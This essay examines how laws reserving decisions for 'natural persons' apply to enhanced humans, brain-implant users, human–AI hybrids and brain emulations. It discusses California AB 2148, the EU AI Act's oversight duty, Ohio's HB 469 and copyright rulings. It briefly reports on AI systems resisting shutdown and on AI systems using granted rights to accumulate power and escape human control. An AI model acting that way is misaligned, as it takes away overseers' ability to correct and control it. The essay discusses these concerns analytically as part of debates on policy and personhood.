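# Who counts as human when a decision is reserved for humans: enhanced, uploaded and AI-augmented minds

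## Rules that reserve decisions for humans, and the minds that test them

A human-decision requirement is a rule that a human must make, approve or be able to veto a certain decision. Some of these rules are very old, such as the rule that jurors must be people, which for centuries nobody needed to write down. Now that AI systems can do much of the work of teachers, clerks and analysts, legislators and companies have begun to state the requirement explicitly, usually with the word "human" or the legal phrase "natural person", and usually without defining either. The lack of a definition does no harm for almost everyone alive, but it matters when the decision-maker has a much altered brain, acts through an implant, shares the thinking with a machine, or is a computer model of somebody's brain.

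A recent example is California's Assembly Bill 2148, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 June 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The education news outlet EdSource reported that the bill is meant to ensure that humans, not AI, teach the state's schoolchildren. The operative text, which appears in CalMatters' *AB 2148* (2026), is only a few lines long. It begins "Both of the following mean a natural person" and then lists public school employees, from teachers and principals to nurses and social workers, and contractors performing services in a public school. No legislator voted against the bill on the floor of either house. The bill reserves decisions only indirectly, by reserving the jobs of people who make them, such as teachers who grade pupils and principals who suspend them.

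The bill does not define "natural person", but its purpose is clear enough. *AB 2148* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version by staff of the California Assembly Committee on Education, states that school employees should be "natural, human persons" and that pupils should deal with them "and not AI". The California Federation of Teachers, a union, had told the committee that software had already replaced every teacher at two private schools in the state. The bill does not let a public school put a chatbot in charge of a class, and its drafters do not seem to have had any other case in mind.

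### Natural persons and legal persons

Drafters use "natural person" to mean an individual human being, as opposed to a company or other legal person. Lawyers did not devise the phrase to tell humans from machines. A legal person is anything the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, able to own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Natural persons have this standing because they are human. Other legal persons have it because a legislature or a court gave it to them. Companies are by far the most common of these, though New Zealand has given the same standing to a river.

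This is useful in AB 2148. California already required a community college instructor to be "a person", a word that includes companies in many statutes, and the added adjective excludes them. Read literally, the bill excludes too many companies, because a cleaning firm is also a contractor performing services in a public school. But the committee's staff wrote of contractors "filling these roles", meaning the staff roles, and a court would probably read the contractor clause that way.

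Deciding which new minds are persons in law will not fully settle which roles they may hold. A company is a legal person that can own a school building, employ the people who work there and sue parents over unpaid fees, but it cannot be the teacher. It cannot be a juror either, because federal law in the United States requires jurors to be citizens of at least eighteen who can read and write English. Legal personhood is a set of rights and duties, and a state can assign some without the others. It might let a brain emulation own property, or make it liable for damage it causes, and still keep it off juries. Natural personhood does not settle everything either, since a child of six is a natural person but may not sit on a jury or teach algebra.

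### A broader duty: human oversight

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the same phrase in a much wider duty. Article 14 covers "high-risk" AI systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Providers must design these systems so that natural persons can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

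The duty does not apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of July 2026, it begins on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as those under Annex I. It was postponed partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines and only one published standard, on quality management.

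Even with standards, compliance will be hard to check. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two approaches. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that the overseer has had training and that a stop button exists. This takes few resources, but the overseer may still catch nothing. An experiment can measure whether overseers spot bad outputs and override them, but it takes far more resources and its results may not apply to another workplace. Nearly all of this difficulty comes from having to judge whether oversight is "effective". Langer and colleagues take for granted who counts as a natural person, as does the text of Article 14.

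Companies also write such rules for themselves. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence and forbids the models to resist shutdown by authorised people, according to a September summary, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026).

### Four kinds of mind

An enhanced person is a biological human whose thinking has been improved by drugs, stimulation, genetic selection or similar means. Mild cases exist today. People take stimulants to stay alert, and some companies rank embryos by genetic scores that weakly predict intelligence. Nobody has yet produced a person whose reasoning ordinary colleagues cannot follow, but suppose such a person sat on a three-member parole board. She would be a natural person on any reading, so the board would satisfy the rule about its composition. But a board has three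 members partly so that they can check one another, and it would lose much of that benefit if the other two could only take her word for things.

A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that links the brain to a computer by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it. A small number of people have implanted BCIs, mostly through clinical trials, and paralysed patients have used them to move cursors, type and produce synthetic speech. Software estimates what the user is trying to do from patterns of neural activity, rather than reading a finished decision. A paralysed official might use an implant to approve large payments. If it registers "approve" and the money goes out, but she says she was still thinking about it, a rule that requires only a natural person's approval leaves it unclear whether she gave it.

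A human–AI hybrid is a person and an AI system that make decisions together so closely that their contributions are hard to separate. Looser partnerships are already common. The California Assembly Committee on Education cites a figure of 53 per cent for educators who used AI for school in 2025. A teacher might use an AI system to mark thirty essays, before changing two of the marks herself and signing the list. She is a natural person and a school employee, so AB 2148 does not prohibit this. Perhaps she decided the other twenty-eight grades if she read the essays and agreed with the marks, but perhaps not if she only skimmed the list, and the signed list would not show which she did.

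An emulation, or upload, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. No emulation of a human exists. If one did, a teacher might die at sixty and her emulation, with her memories and way of teaching, might apply for her old post the following week. One could argue that the emulation is the same natural person on different hardware, or equally that it is not a natural person, because natural persons are born and have bodies, but a program that would seem to fit the definition of AI already in California's Education Code. AB 2148 would govern the application, but it is unclear how it would apply.

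Only the emulation's status as a "natural person" is doubtful. Enhanced people, BCI users and the human partner in a hybrid are plainly natural persons, but a rule that uses the phrase may still fail to secure what its author wanted when it is applied to them.

### The dilemma for a drafter

A drafter could close these gaps by defining a human narrowly, as a biological person who thinks with an ordinary brain and without much help. But AI systems keep improving, while people who meet that definition improve slowly if at all, so over time they would understand a shrinking share of the decisions that reach them. They could insist on following every step, which would delay every decision, or approve what they cannot follow, which would leave the actual decision to the machine. Article 14 already contains this tension, since it requires overseers to be natural persons and oversight to be effective.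 There may be some future system that no unaided natural person can oversee effectively.

The harm done by limiting reserved decisions to present human ability depends on why they are reserved. The teachers' union based much of its case on the trust between teacher and pupil, which a teacher can earn without outthinking the software. A jury's authority comes partly from its members being the defendant's fellow citizens, who were never supposed to be the cleverest judges available. The limit does little harm in these cases, but a great deal where the human is there to catch the machine's mistakes.

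Widening a human-decision requirement so that more kinds of minds satisfy it would let more capable minds make the reserved decisions while keeping those decisions, in some sense, human. But it is hard to know where to stop. If the emulated teacher qualifies, then presumably she still qualifies after a series of small edits that make her more patient, quicker, and more agreeable to the school district. A still looser definition might admit a language model trained on recordings of her lessons, which a vendor sells under her name for far less than a teacher costs. The district could then buy the model and still comply with a law whose whole purpose was to prevent that purchase.

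A wider definition of "human" might be a compromise between keeping decisions limited by present human ability and handing them to machines, or it might hand them to machines while keeping the word "human" in the statute. The answer may differ between implants and emulations, and between schools and courts.

California's legislators in effect left the matter to the courts. One advantage is that a judge with a real applicant in front of her will know things about the technology that nobody knew in 2026. But she will rule late, after a school has come to depend on the system, and the companies selling it may well have the most to spend on lawyers.

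### Status, authorship and counting

"Was this decision made by a human?" combines three separate questions, and much confusion comes from answering one and assuming that the answer settles the others.

The question of status is whether the decider is the right kind of being. The emulated teacher raises it when she applies for her old job. A rule that answers this question contains a status test.

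An authorship test determines whether a decision came from the decider rather than from a machine working with them. Suppose an AI system recommends suspending a pupil and drafts the letter, and the principal signs it without ever opening the file. Although she is undoubtedly human, the decision was hardly hers.

A counting rule fixes how many deciders, votes or independent checks a group of related minds supplies. One such group is a lineage, meaning an original person together with all the emulations copied from them. Suppose three emulations, all copied from one retired superintendent, sit on a panel that hears expulsion cases. Even if each counted as human and reached her own view, the pupil would still have reason to complain of facing one person three times.

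The same case can raise more than one of these questions. The enhanced member of the parole board is human and her vote is her own, but her two colleagues' votes may really be hers as well.

AB 2148 as enacted is only a status test, so a principal who does whatever a program recommends complies with it in full. The March 2026 version would also have barred schools from disciplining or dismissing educators on the basis of information produced by AI, a rough attempt to keep machines from effectively making those decisions. According to EdSource, legislators cut the bill back heavily because they were worried about how it would work in practice. Some of the committee's worries, about a separate provision that let teachers switch technology off, show how hard such lines are to draw, since many programs, including spellcheckers, contain AI that their users never notice. Legislators kept the part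 that is easiest to apply, at least while every applicant is an ordinary human being.

Article 14 comes closer to requiring that a human author the decision, because it demands that overseers be able to reverse an output and remain alert to automation bias. But the duty is mainly to supply a system that people can oversee, and an overseer may have the power to reject an output without ever seriously considering doing so. The Article also requires at least two natural persons to confirm certain biometric identifications, though its drafters had no reason to ask whether two copies of one person would count as two.

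## Choosing a test of who is human

A drafter who needs a status test should start from the harm the rule is meant to prevent. A test that keeps chatbots out of classrooms may be no use for deciding who can approve the release of a dangerous AI system. Statutes seldom include reasons for requiring a human decision, but five reasons account for most of these requirements, and each concerns a different property of the decider. Being human in the ordinary sense is usually only a convenient sign of that property.

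### What the rules protect

Some rules exist so that someone can be held to account. A human official can lose her job, her money or her liberty over a bad decision, and she knows this when she decides. In *Should AIs be people too?*, a Future of Life Institute essay opposing legal personhood for AI, Brakel (2026) asks whether taking money from an AI system would affect it as a fine affects a person, and whether the threat of switching it off would work like the threat of prison. Brakel answers that nobody knows, and also warns that firms could set up AI entities to take risks the firms would not take themselves, then let those entities fail when things went wrong. Accountability therefore needs a decision-maker whom the law can reach, who has something to lose, and who can still be identified as the same person when the penalty is imposed.

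Juries, referendums and school boards rest on the idea that people who will live with a decision should make it. On that view, exposure to the consequences is what matters, and being human is a poor guide to it, since any given school district's decisions don't affect nearly all humans. An emulation would be exposed to only some of the consequences. She might pay local taxes and have grandchildren in the district's schools, but she would never need its ambulances, and a heatwave would affect her only if it shut down a data centre.

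Respect for the person judged is harder to define. Someone facing prison or expulsion may feel entitled to a judge who can understand what the punishment would be like. That judge would need to have experiences, or at least a life enough like the other person's to imagine their position. The defendant's beliefs also matter, since a defendant who thinks she is facing a machine may feel insulted even if the machine is conscious and nobody knows it.

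When a human is there to catch a machine's mistakes, it matters most that she does not make the same ones, which depends on how she thinks and what she relies on. A radiologist with thirty years of practice is a real check on software that reads scans. A younger colleague who learned the work by studying the software's answers is a much weaker check, though she is just as human. An emulation of the older radiologist might well be a better check than the younger colleague.

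Finally, some rules aim to keep power away from AI systems and whoever controls them. This aim has wide public support in the United States. Brakel cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered voters said that AI should always remain a tool under human control, while 11 per cent thought advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. A test for these rules should depend on whether a machine or its owner can make, alter or multiply deciders of a given kind. Ordinary humans are hard to mass-produce or control, because they take about eighteen years to raise and often disagree with the people who raised them. An emulation does badly on this test, however human her mind is, because whoever runs the computer can copy, pause or edit her.

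Many rules serve more than one of these purposes. The teachers' union that backed California's AB 2148 spoke mainly of trust between teacher and pupil, which is closest to respect, whereas the oversight duty in the EU's AI Act is largely meant to catch errors. Explaining in either text why a human is required would help a future judge more than adding another adjective before "person".

### Species and birth

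The simplest test is whether the decider is a member of the human species who was born. United States federal law has a similar test. Under section 8 of Title 1 of the United States Code, which Congress enacted in 2002, the words "person", "human being", "child" and "individual" in federal statutes and regulations "shall include" every infant member of the species *Homo sapiens* who is born alive. An infant is born alive if it is completely expelled or extracted from the mother and then shows a sign of life, such as breathing or a heartbeat.

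However, Congress wrote "include" rather than "mean", so Section 8 guarantees that the word "person" covers newborns but leaves open who else it covers. An emulation could not rely on the section, because she is not an infant and was not born, but a court that wanted to exclude her would need other grounds.

The best argument for a species test is that people count as human whatever their abilities. In *Robot Rights without Human Frights*, Fasel argues that the main threat to human status comes from scholars who base AI's entitlements on its individual characteristics, and proposes basing them on group membership instead. Fasel is writing about what rights robots might have, and the proposal would not necessarily exclude them, but the same worry applies to deciding who counts as human. If people must be clever or sensitive enough to count as human for some purpose, some people will be excluded.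 A species test avoids this, and it is usually easy to apply because most people have a birth certificate.

A test based on birth can still admit the wrong mind. In *Not Quite Like Us?*, an essay on whether machines and part-machine humans can be natural persons, Gervais (2023) describes replacing parts of a brain one after another while keeping the same layout. If a company did this to a state official over ten years, using components that it updates remotely, her birth certificate would still be valid, but the company might by then control her as fully as it controls its chatbots.

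The test can also exclude someone who should count as human. A child who had grown in an artificial womb would never have been expelled or extracted from her mother, so she would not meet the definition of "born alive". Hardly anyone would want that to keep her off a jury at twenty-five. Because the definition uses the word "include", a court could still count her as a person, but a drafter who copied it into a new law and changed "include" to "mean" would remove that option.

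### Legal status

Under a legal-status test, a decider counts as human if the law already recognises them as the right sort of person. The test's main appeal is that an elected legislature decides who qualifies, and the clerk who checks applications only has to look at a document. Gervais treats the question of who is a natural person as separate from, and harder than, the question of legal personhood in general.

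But the law has often been wrong. Brakel recalls that in *Dred Scott* (1857), the United States Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not extend citizenship to people of black African descent. At that time, a rule that reserved decisions for those with full legal standing would have excluded millions of people who were human by any reasonable test.

A test of legal personhood might soon admit the wrong minds as well. According to *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026), Delaware is exploring a single-member, company-like entity that an AI agent would run entirely. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, proposes giving AI systems the basic private-law rights that corporations have, in order to make violent conflict with humans less likely. An AI system would then satisfy a requirement that "a person" approve something. Requiring a "natural person"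 is safer, but a legislature could extend that term to AI systems too.

### Seven features of an author

When a statute does not define who counts as human, a court has to work out the meaning from the rest of the text. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, did this at length in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register the copyright in a picture and named his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. The Copyright Act does not define "author", but the court concluded from seven features of the Act that an author must be human. In March 2026, the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

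The court's seven features fit an ordinary machine poorly, but an emulation is a closer case. Suppose the California teacher who died at sixty has been running as an emulation for a year and has written a geometry textbook.

Copyright belongs to the author as soon as the work exists, so the court reasoned that an author must be able to own property. The emulation could own the textbook's copyright only if the law let her. A transfer of copyright needs the owner's signature, and the court observed that machines lack the legal capacity to give one. The emulation could reproduce the teacher's signature perfectly, with a robotic arm or a cryptographic key, but whether the signature bound anyone would again depend on the law.

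Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years. The emulation might run for centuries, or stop for a decade and start again, and the Copyright Office would not know when to start counting the seventy years. If the teacher's life ended with her body, she wrote the book after her death. The Act also passes certain rights to a dead author's widow or widower, children and grandchildren. The teacher had a husband and two children, but her husband is a widower only if she is dead. The Act also refers to an author's nationality and domicile. The teacher was an American domiciled in California, but the computer that runs the emulation may be in Ireland.

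She does much better on intention. Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into a single work, and the court said that machines have no minds and intend nothing. An emulation detailed enough to act as the teacher would must do something very like planning a chapter and changing her mind about it. A sceptical judge could call this simulated intention, but would have to argue for that.

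The Act's treatment of machines counts heavily against her. It defines a computer program as a set of instructions for bringing about a certain result, treats machines as tools that help authors, and assumes they have owners who may repair them. An emulation fits the definition of a program, and somebody presumably owns the computer it runs on.

Of the seven features, only intention depends on what the emulation is like as a mind. Property and signature depend on the legal capacity that she would be asking the court to recognise, while lifespan, family and domicile depend on whether she is the woman who died. The court found a requirement of humanity in the Act as a whole and did not treat any single feature as necessary. An author need not have children, and married women in the nineteenth century wrote copyrightable books although the law of coverture, which gave husbands control of their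 wives' property, barred them from owning the copyrights.

An emulation would probably lose under that reading, although the court was not considering a machine with a plausible claim to have once been a person. The court mentioned Data, the android in *Star Trek* whose intelligence is comparable to a human's, and left such cases to Congress. Anyone drafting a requirement for a human decision should expect other courts to read it the same way. If a statute refers to the decider's age, address and next of kin, those references will affect how courts interpret "human", even if nobody chose them for that purpose.

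### Living tissue

A substrate test classifies a mind by what it runs on. The biological version requires the decider's thinking to take place in living human tissue. The best argument for this version comes from *AIs are not people* (Belrose, 2026), a former AI researcher's case against machine consciousness. It argues that software can be copied, reset and repeated without limit, whereas an organism is a unique individual that keeps learning and forgetting and can never return to an earlier state. Belrose concludes that AI can never be conscious, which is much harder to establish. Someone drafting the rule can use the contrast without accepting that conclusion, because a decider who can't be backed up or copied is easier to punish and harder to multiply.

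The usual objection is that the test is prejudiced. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, quotes the legal scholars Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who regard denying legal personhood to autonomous artificial agents as, at best, "chauvinistic". It also says that another scholar, Lawrence Solum, was uneasy that the denial resembled slave owners' reasoning, though he finally rejected the comparison. The objection is strongest when a rule decides who may be hurt or owned. It is weaker when a rule decides who may sit on a licensing panel, because the excluded minds lose much less.

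Some American lawmakers apply a substrate test in reverse, by excluding software. Hoel and Aguirre count at least four states that explicitly prohibit AI personhood, and Ohio may join them. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and bar them from any form of legal personhood. The bill was introduced on 23 September 2025 (Strohacker 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). In late November 2026 it was still in a House committee, according to the Ohio General Assembly's tracking page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, and neither chamber had passed it.

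The bill defines AI as any software, machine or system "capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions", such as learning or problem solving, that produces its outputs by data-driven algorithms, rules-based logic "or other computational methods". An emulation is software that models a human brain in order to do what that brain did, which is a very clear case of simulating humanlike cognition. Her lawyer might point out that her brain model follows equations for neurons and was not trained on data as a chatbot is, but "other computational methods" seems to cover that. The lawyer might also argue that her thinking is human, and so neither humanlike nor simulated. To accept this, a judge would first have to decide what an emulation is, which the definition was supposed to settle.

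Under the bill, if the emulated teacher moved to Columbus, her marriage would have no effect in Ohio, and her savings would belong to whoever was responsible for running her. She could not be a company director. Nobody could hold her liable for harm she caused, because the bill makes any attempt to do so void. That provision would legally disqualify her from every role that needs an accountable decider, even if she were as easy to shame or deter as she had been in life.

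People with implants pose a less obvious problem. The software that interprets a BCI user's brain signals may well be AI under the bill, which has no provision for a natural person who is partly an AI system. A court would surely treat a paralysed man who moves a cursor by implant as a person using a device. The answer is less certain for someone whose implant does much of her remembering and reasoning. The definitions also look unfinished in other ways. Strohacker notes that the bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term.

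A biological test would have the same problem. Gervais imagines a soldier with machine parts who claims protection under the Geneva Conventions. A soldier with a machine arm is obviously still human, but Gervais finds the case harder when the device is involved in the soldier's thinking. A strict test would wrongly exclude an Alzheimer's patient whose memory depended on a chip. A lenient one would require only that most of her thinking be biological, which nobody knows how to measure. Either version might wrongly count a machine grown from human cells as human. Gervais reports that some developers already use biological tissue in neural networks. A large enough network of human neurons in a vendor's laboratory would be living human tissue, but the vendor would own and train it like any other product.

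### Mental capacity

A capacity test classifies a decider by what it can do or feel. The relevant capacities might include reasoning, self-control, understanding of other people and the ability to suffer. Sunstein (2026), in *Does AI Have Rights?*, treats the capacity to experience emotions as necessary and sufficient for having rights. Hoel and Aguirre set a stricter test for a natural kind of personhood, requiring a unified conscious experience that lasts over time and can be good or bad for the one who has it. Gervais prefers "sapience", roughly the way reason and emotion work together to guide behaviour. He thinks the legal difference between humans and machines lies more in how they think than in what they achieve.

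The argument for capacity tests is that they directly measure what a role requires. Being born human isn't enough to qualify someone as a surgeon, for example. But these three proposals concern rights or personhood, and applying them to decisions reserved for humans can give strange results. By Sunstein's criterion, a dog would have rights because it has emotions, but having emotions doesn't make it fit to serve on a jury.

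Tests of reasoning fail for a different reason, which is that machines can pass them. Gervais observed in 2023 that machines matched or beat humans at dozens of tasks that only humans had recently been able to do, and the list is now much longer. An exam in logic and law would admit many AI systems, and a pass mark high enough to keep them out would exclude many ordinary people. A capacity test may be a sensible extra requirement for a demanding role, but it is a bad way to tell humans from machines.

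### Continuity with a person once born

Another approach is to accept any mind that continues the life of someone who was once born. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), a set of tentative claims by Bostrom and Shulman, two researchers then at Oxford, says that emulation can count as survival for the person emulated, much as waking from a coma does. On that view, a parole board member who uploads should keep his seat. To cover people gestated in artificial wombs, the test would need only a sensible definition of birth.

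The best argument for the test, at least for anyone worried about AI, is that it ties every decision-maker to a person who grew up among other people. A company could not design a suitable voter from nothing. It would have to start with somebody who had a childhood and her own opinions, and who could refuse to have her brain scanned.

The company could still alter the emulation it got. If it made the emulation a little more agreeable each month, the emulation might continue the original person's life at every step, and the test would wrongly admit it long after the original's judgement had gone. How much change is too much depends on contested theories of personal identity. The test would also exclude a child who began life as software, even if emulated parents had raised her for twenty years and she had turned out much like other people's daughters. Whether excluding her is wrong depends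 on why the decision is reserved for humans. If the reason is respect for the person being judged, the exclusion would be hard to justify to her.

### Equivalence in function and experience

Bostrom and Shulman also offer two principles that suggest a wider test. Both concern moral status, which a being has if its interests matter for its own sake. Under the principle of substrate non-discrimination, two beings that function alike and have the same conscious experience have equal moral status, even if they are made of different materials. Under the principle of ontogeny non-discrimination, the same is true of beings that differ only in how they came into existence. A test based on these principles would admit anyone who functions and has conscious experiences as a human does.

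They are attractive because it is hard to say why carbon should matter in itself. If a surgeon replaced one neuron with a perfect artificial substitute, few people would think the patient deserved slightly less care. Bostrom and Shulman say there may be exceptions. The philosopher Mary Anne Warren holds that relationships can raise a being's moral status, so that a human baby ranks higher than its abilities alone would justify. Shelly Kagan gives weight to what a being could easily have been. Either view might give different moral status to two minds that are alike on the inside.

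A test based on experience would be hard for a licensing board to use in practice. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, argue that no empirical test can establish without further interpretation that some measured quality amounts to consciousness. Researchers have tried to estimate the probability that an AI system is conscious by combining many theories. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, reports that the latest such model gives answers from 1 to 80 per cent, depending on the assumptions.

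Even if somebody solved the measurement problem, the test would misclassify some minds. It would admit a newly designed mind with ordinary human abilities and feelings, even if it were one of ten thousand that a company had built to favour its own products. It might exclude an enhanced person because her functionality no longer matches any ordinary human's. Bostrom and Shulman are not committed to excluding her, since they claim only that equivalence is sufficient for equal status.

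### Equal status without equal power

Bostrom and Shulman do not think that moral equals must have equal political power. Their main concern is that digital minds could become an abused caste merely because they are machines, and they accept that societies may need to limit the principles to make them workable. For instance, they suggest that a state might restrict the political power of copies made illegally in bulk, to remove the incentive to make them. They write that once societies can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, they must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

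Hoel and Aguirre worry more about giving machines rights than about treating them unfairly. They think current artificial neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and argue that any consciousness in frontier systems would be the wrong kind for personhood, particularly as those systems come to work in swarms. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, his summary of their paper, Hoel (2026) rejects ruling out personhood merely because a mind runs on silicon. But he argues that rights exist to free their holders from control, and that AI systems would use almost any rights they received to gain more rights. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that natural persons control AI systems, so their plan depends heavily on who counts as a natural person.

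Their case concerns frontier AI, and neither the abstract nor the introduction mentions emulations. Their requirement of a single lasting subject might even count in an emulation's favor, since a faithful copy of a brain should have whatever unity the brain had. In his paper on qualiaphobic networks, which are designed to have as little potential for consciousness as possible, Hoel treats likeness to the human brain as a reason to take a system's potential for consciousness seriously. But he also notes that neural networks running as computer programs would not be conscious under integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how strongly the parts of a physical system act on one another as a whole. If that prediction extends to emulations, even a perfect one would feel nothing on an ordinary computer. Bostrom and Shulman reject the theory and expect sufficiently faithful emulations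 to be conscious.

Both sides accept that silicon minds could in principle have moral status, and both regard copying as a serious danger to voting. They disagree about whether a state can grant status and still withhold power. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, support the view that it can by arguing that American law could recognise some future AI systems as natural persons and still require an off-switch that suspends a system while preserving its weights and state.

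There are historical precedents for both views. Hoel points out that companies have gained many person-like rights over several hundred years, including the right to spend money on elections. But children and resident foreigners have long had extensive rights without a vote in national elections. This favours Bostrom and Shulman's separation, at least for human-decision requirements. A seat on a panel gives its holder power over other people, and the case for protecting an emulation from torture or deletion does not establish that she should have that power. Hoel and Aguirre's warning is still a good reason to write the limit on power into the same law that grants the protection, because the limit may be much harder to add once emulations have lawyers and money.

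### How the four kinds of mind fare

The table applies each test to the decider as a being and leaves aside whether the decision was really hers.

| Test | Enhanced person | BCI user | Human–AI hybrid | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species and birth | Passes | Passes | The person passes; the AI fails | Fails |
| Legal status | Passes | Passes | The person passes; the AI fails unless a legislature admits it | Fails unless a legislature admits her |
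| Living tissue | Passes | Passes, with doubt if the implant does much of the thinking | The person passes; the AI fails | Fails |
| Mental capacity | Passes | Passes | The person passes; the AI may pass a test of reasoning | Passes on reasoning; feeling is disputed |
| Continuity with a person once born | Passes | Passes | The person passes; the AI fails | Passes until editing goes too far |
| Equivalence in function and experience | Doubtful if her abilities far exceed the human range | Passes | The person passes; the AI's experience is disputed | Passes if she is faithful and conscious |

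Most of the disagreement is in the last column, which covers the emulation. In the other three cases the person almost always passes a status test, and the difficulties are whether she made the decision and whether anyone else can check it. Whether an emulation counts as human depends almost entirely on which test is used, and the right test varies with the purpose.

Suppose a school district offers the emulated teacher two jobs. In one, she checks the marks an AI program proposes for pupils' essays. She marked essays for thirty-five years, her blind spots differ from the program's, and the district can compare her corrections with those of living teachers. If the rule requires a human for this job only because humans and the program make different errors, she satisfies its purpose, and it hardly matters whether she is conscious. The district only needs to make sure that the company selling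 the program does not also run her.

The other job is a seat on the school board, which is about to vote on giving that company control of admissions and discipline. This vote is reserved for humans to keep power away from AI and its owners. She has the same mind and memories, and perhaps better judgement than her colleagues. But whoever runs her could pause her on the night of the vote, or restore a version saved in March, before she had read the contract.

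## Enhanced people: when some humans think far better than others

Enhanced people pass nearly every test of who is human, so a drafter would need a special definition to exclude them. Jaynes (2021), in *On human genome manipulation and Homo technicus*, tries out a definition of a "natural human" that requires "naturally manipulated" genetic material and human abilities that work without computerised means. Jaynes admits that many cases would challenge the definition, starting with a patient who needs a pacemaker. A woman whose parents had her DNA edited as an embryo to prevent a disease would presumably fail too, while a neighbour whose parents picked her for intelligence from ten unedited embryos would pass.

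Few legislators would want that result. But if enhanced people count as human, reserving decisions for humans does not stop a small group of much cleverer humans from making all of them, which is a problem of equality among humans.

### What enhancement achieves now

Present methods come nowhere near producing such a group. Stimulants help sleep-deprived people most, and the US Air Force has approved one, modafinil, for exhausted pilots. In rested, healthy adults, the average gain on laboratory tests is about a tenth to a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be two or three points on an IQ scale, and it wears off with the drug. Weak electrical currents applied through the scalp have given such inconsistent results that a single figure for their effect would mean little.

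Deep brain stimulation (DBS) has stronger effects. A device implanted in the chest sends a current through electrodes inside the brain, mainly to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. But DBS does not reliably make anyone cleverer. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, cite studies in which it improved patients' verbal memory and others in which it made their speech less fluent or their decisions worse.

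Embryo selection attracts more ambitious claims. Parents having IVF pay a company to read each embryo's DNA and rank them by a polygenic score, which adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants. Live Science (2026) names four companies that sell polygenic selection (Genomic Prediction, Orchid, Herasight and Nucleus) and describes a method meant to cover traits from heart disease to intelligence.

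The gain depends on how many embryos the parents have and how well the score predicts differences between siblings. Emily Merchant, a critic of these claims, writes in UC Davis's Letters and Science magazine that the most recent score for educational attainment explains about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans, about 5 per cent among siblings, and almost none among people of colour. The sibling figure applies here because the embryos are siblings. A score that explains 5 per cent of the variance has a correlation of about 0.22 with the trait, and the best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying these two numbers gives a gain of about a third of the standard deviation among siblings. If that standard deviation is about 11 IQ points, and if the score predicted IQ as well as it predicts schooling, white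 parents with ten embryos could expect a gain of a little under four points.

Even this assumes that every embryo is usable and that the chosen one becomes a baby. *Embryo selection*, an analysis on Gwern.net, estimated that choosing among ten embryos with the best polygenic score available in 2016 would gain about three IQ points, and put the ceiling for this kind of selection at nine. Allowing for the embryos and pregnancies that IVF patients lose reduced the estimate to 0.39 points for one group of patients and 0.68 for another. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* also finds little benefit for continuous traits such as intelligence. Choosing the embryo at lowest risk of a disease can do more, and with some scores it cuts the relative risk by nearly half.

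If selection did raise a group's average IQ by three points, to 103, about 21 per cent of the group would score above 115, compared with 16 per cent of everyone else. That would make little difference to a jury. In *Normal Human Variation*, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) thought that methods able to transform human capacities were unlikely to arrive soon and might never work, but argued that changes within the normal range could still radically affect human life. The philosophical debate is mostly about much larger gains, but it is relevant to drafters because a constitution or jury statute may stay in force for a century.

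### Wikler and the moving bar

In a chapter of *Human Enhancement*, the philosopher Daniel Wikler asked how larger cognitive gains would affect the rights of ordinary adults. The Overcoming Bias post *Future Incompetence* quotes the main steps of his argument. Wikler begins with people who have mild intellectual disabilities. On certain farms they get by and do not think of themselves as slow. In a city they may be unable to cope, because the majority has arranged city life to suit its own abilities. To protect them, a humane state then takes away some of their rights, while leaving them as much free choice as it safely can. Hardly anyone thinks this is wrong in principle, or believes in a natural right to a world simple enough to manage alone.

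If most people were enhanced, they too would arrange life to suit themselves. Contracts, medicines and transport might become so complicated that an ordinary adult would be as vulnerable as the farmhand in the city. The enhanced majority could then restrict that adult's choices for the same humanitarian reason, and Wikler thinks they would be within their rights. He asks whether we object to such guardians on principle or only because we would be the ones restricted.

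The size of the effect depends heavily on where the threshold is set. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, nearly 98 per cent of unenhanced adults qualify to run their own affairs if the threshold is 70, but only about 16 per cent do if it is 115. If six adults in ten gained thirty points each, their average would be 130. About 84 per cent of these enhanced adults would meet the threshold of 115, and they would make up almost nine-tenths of everyone who qualified.

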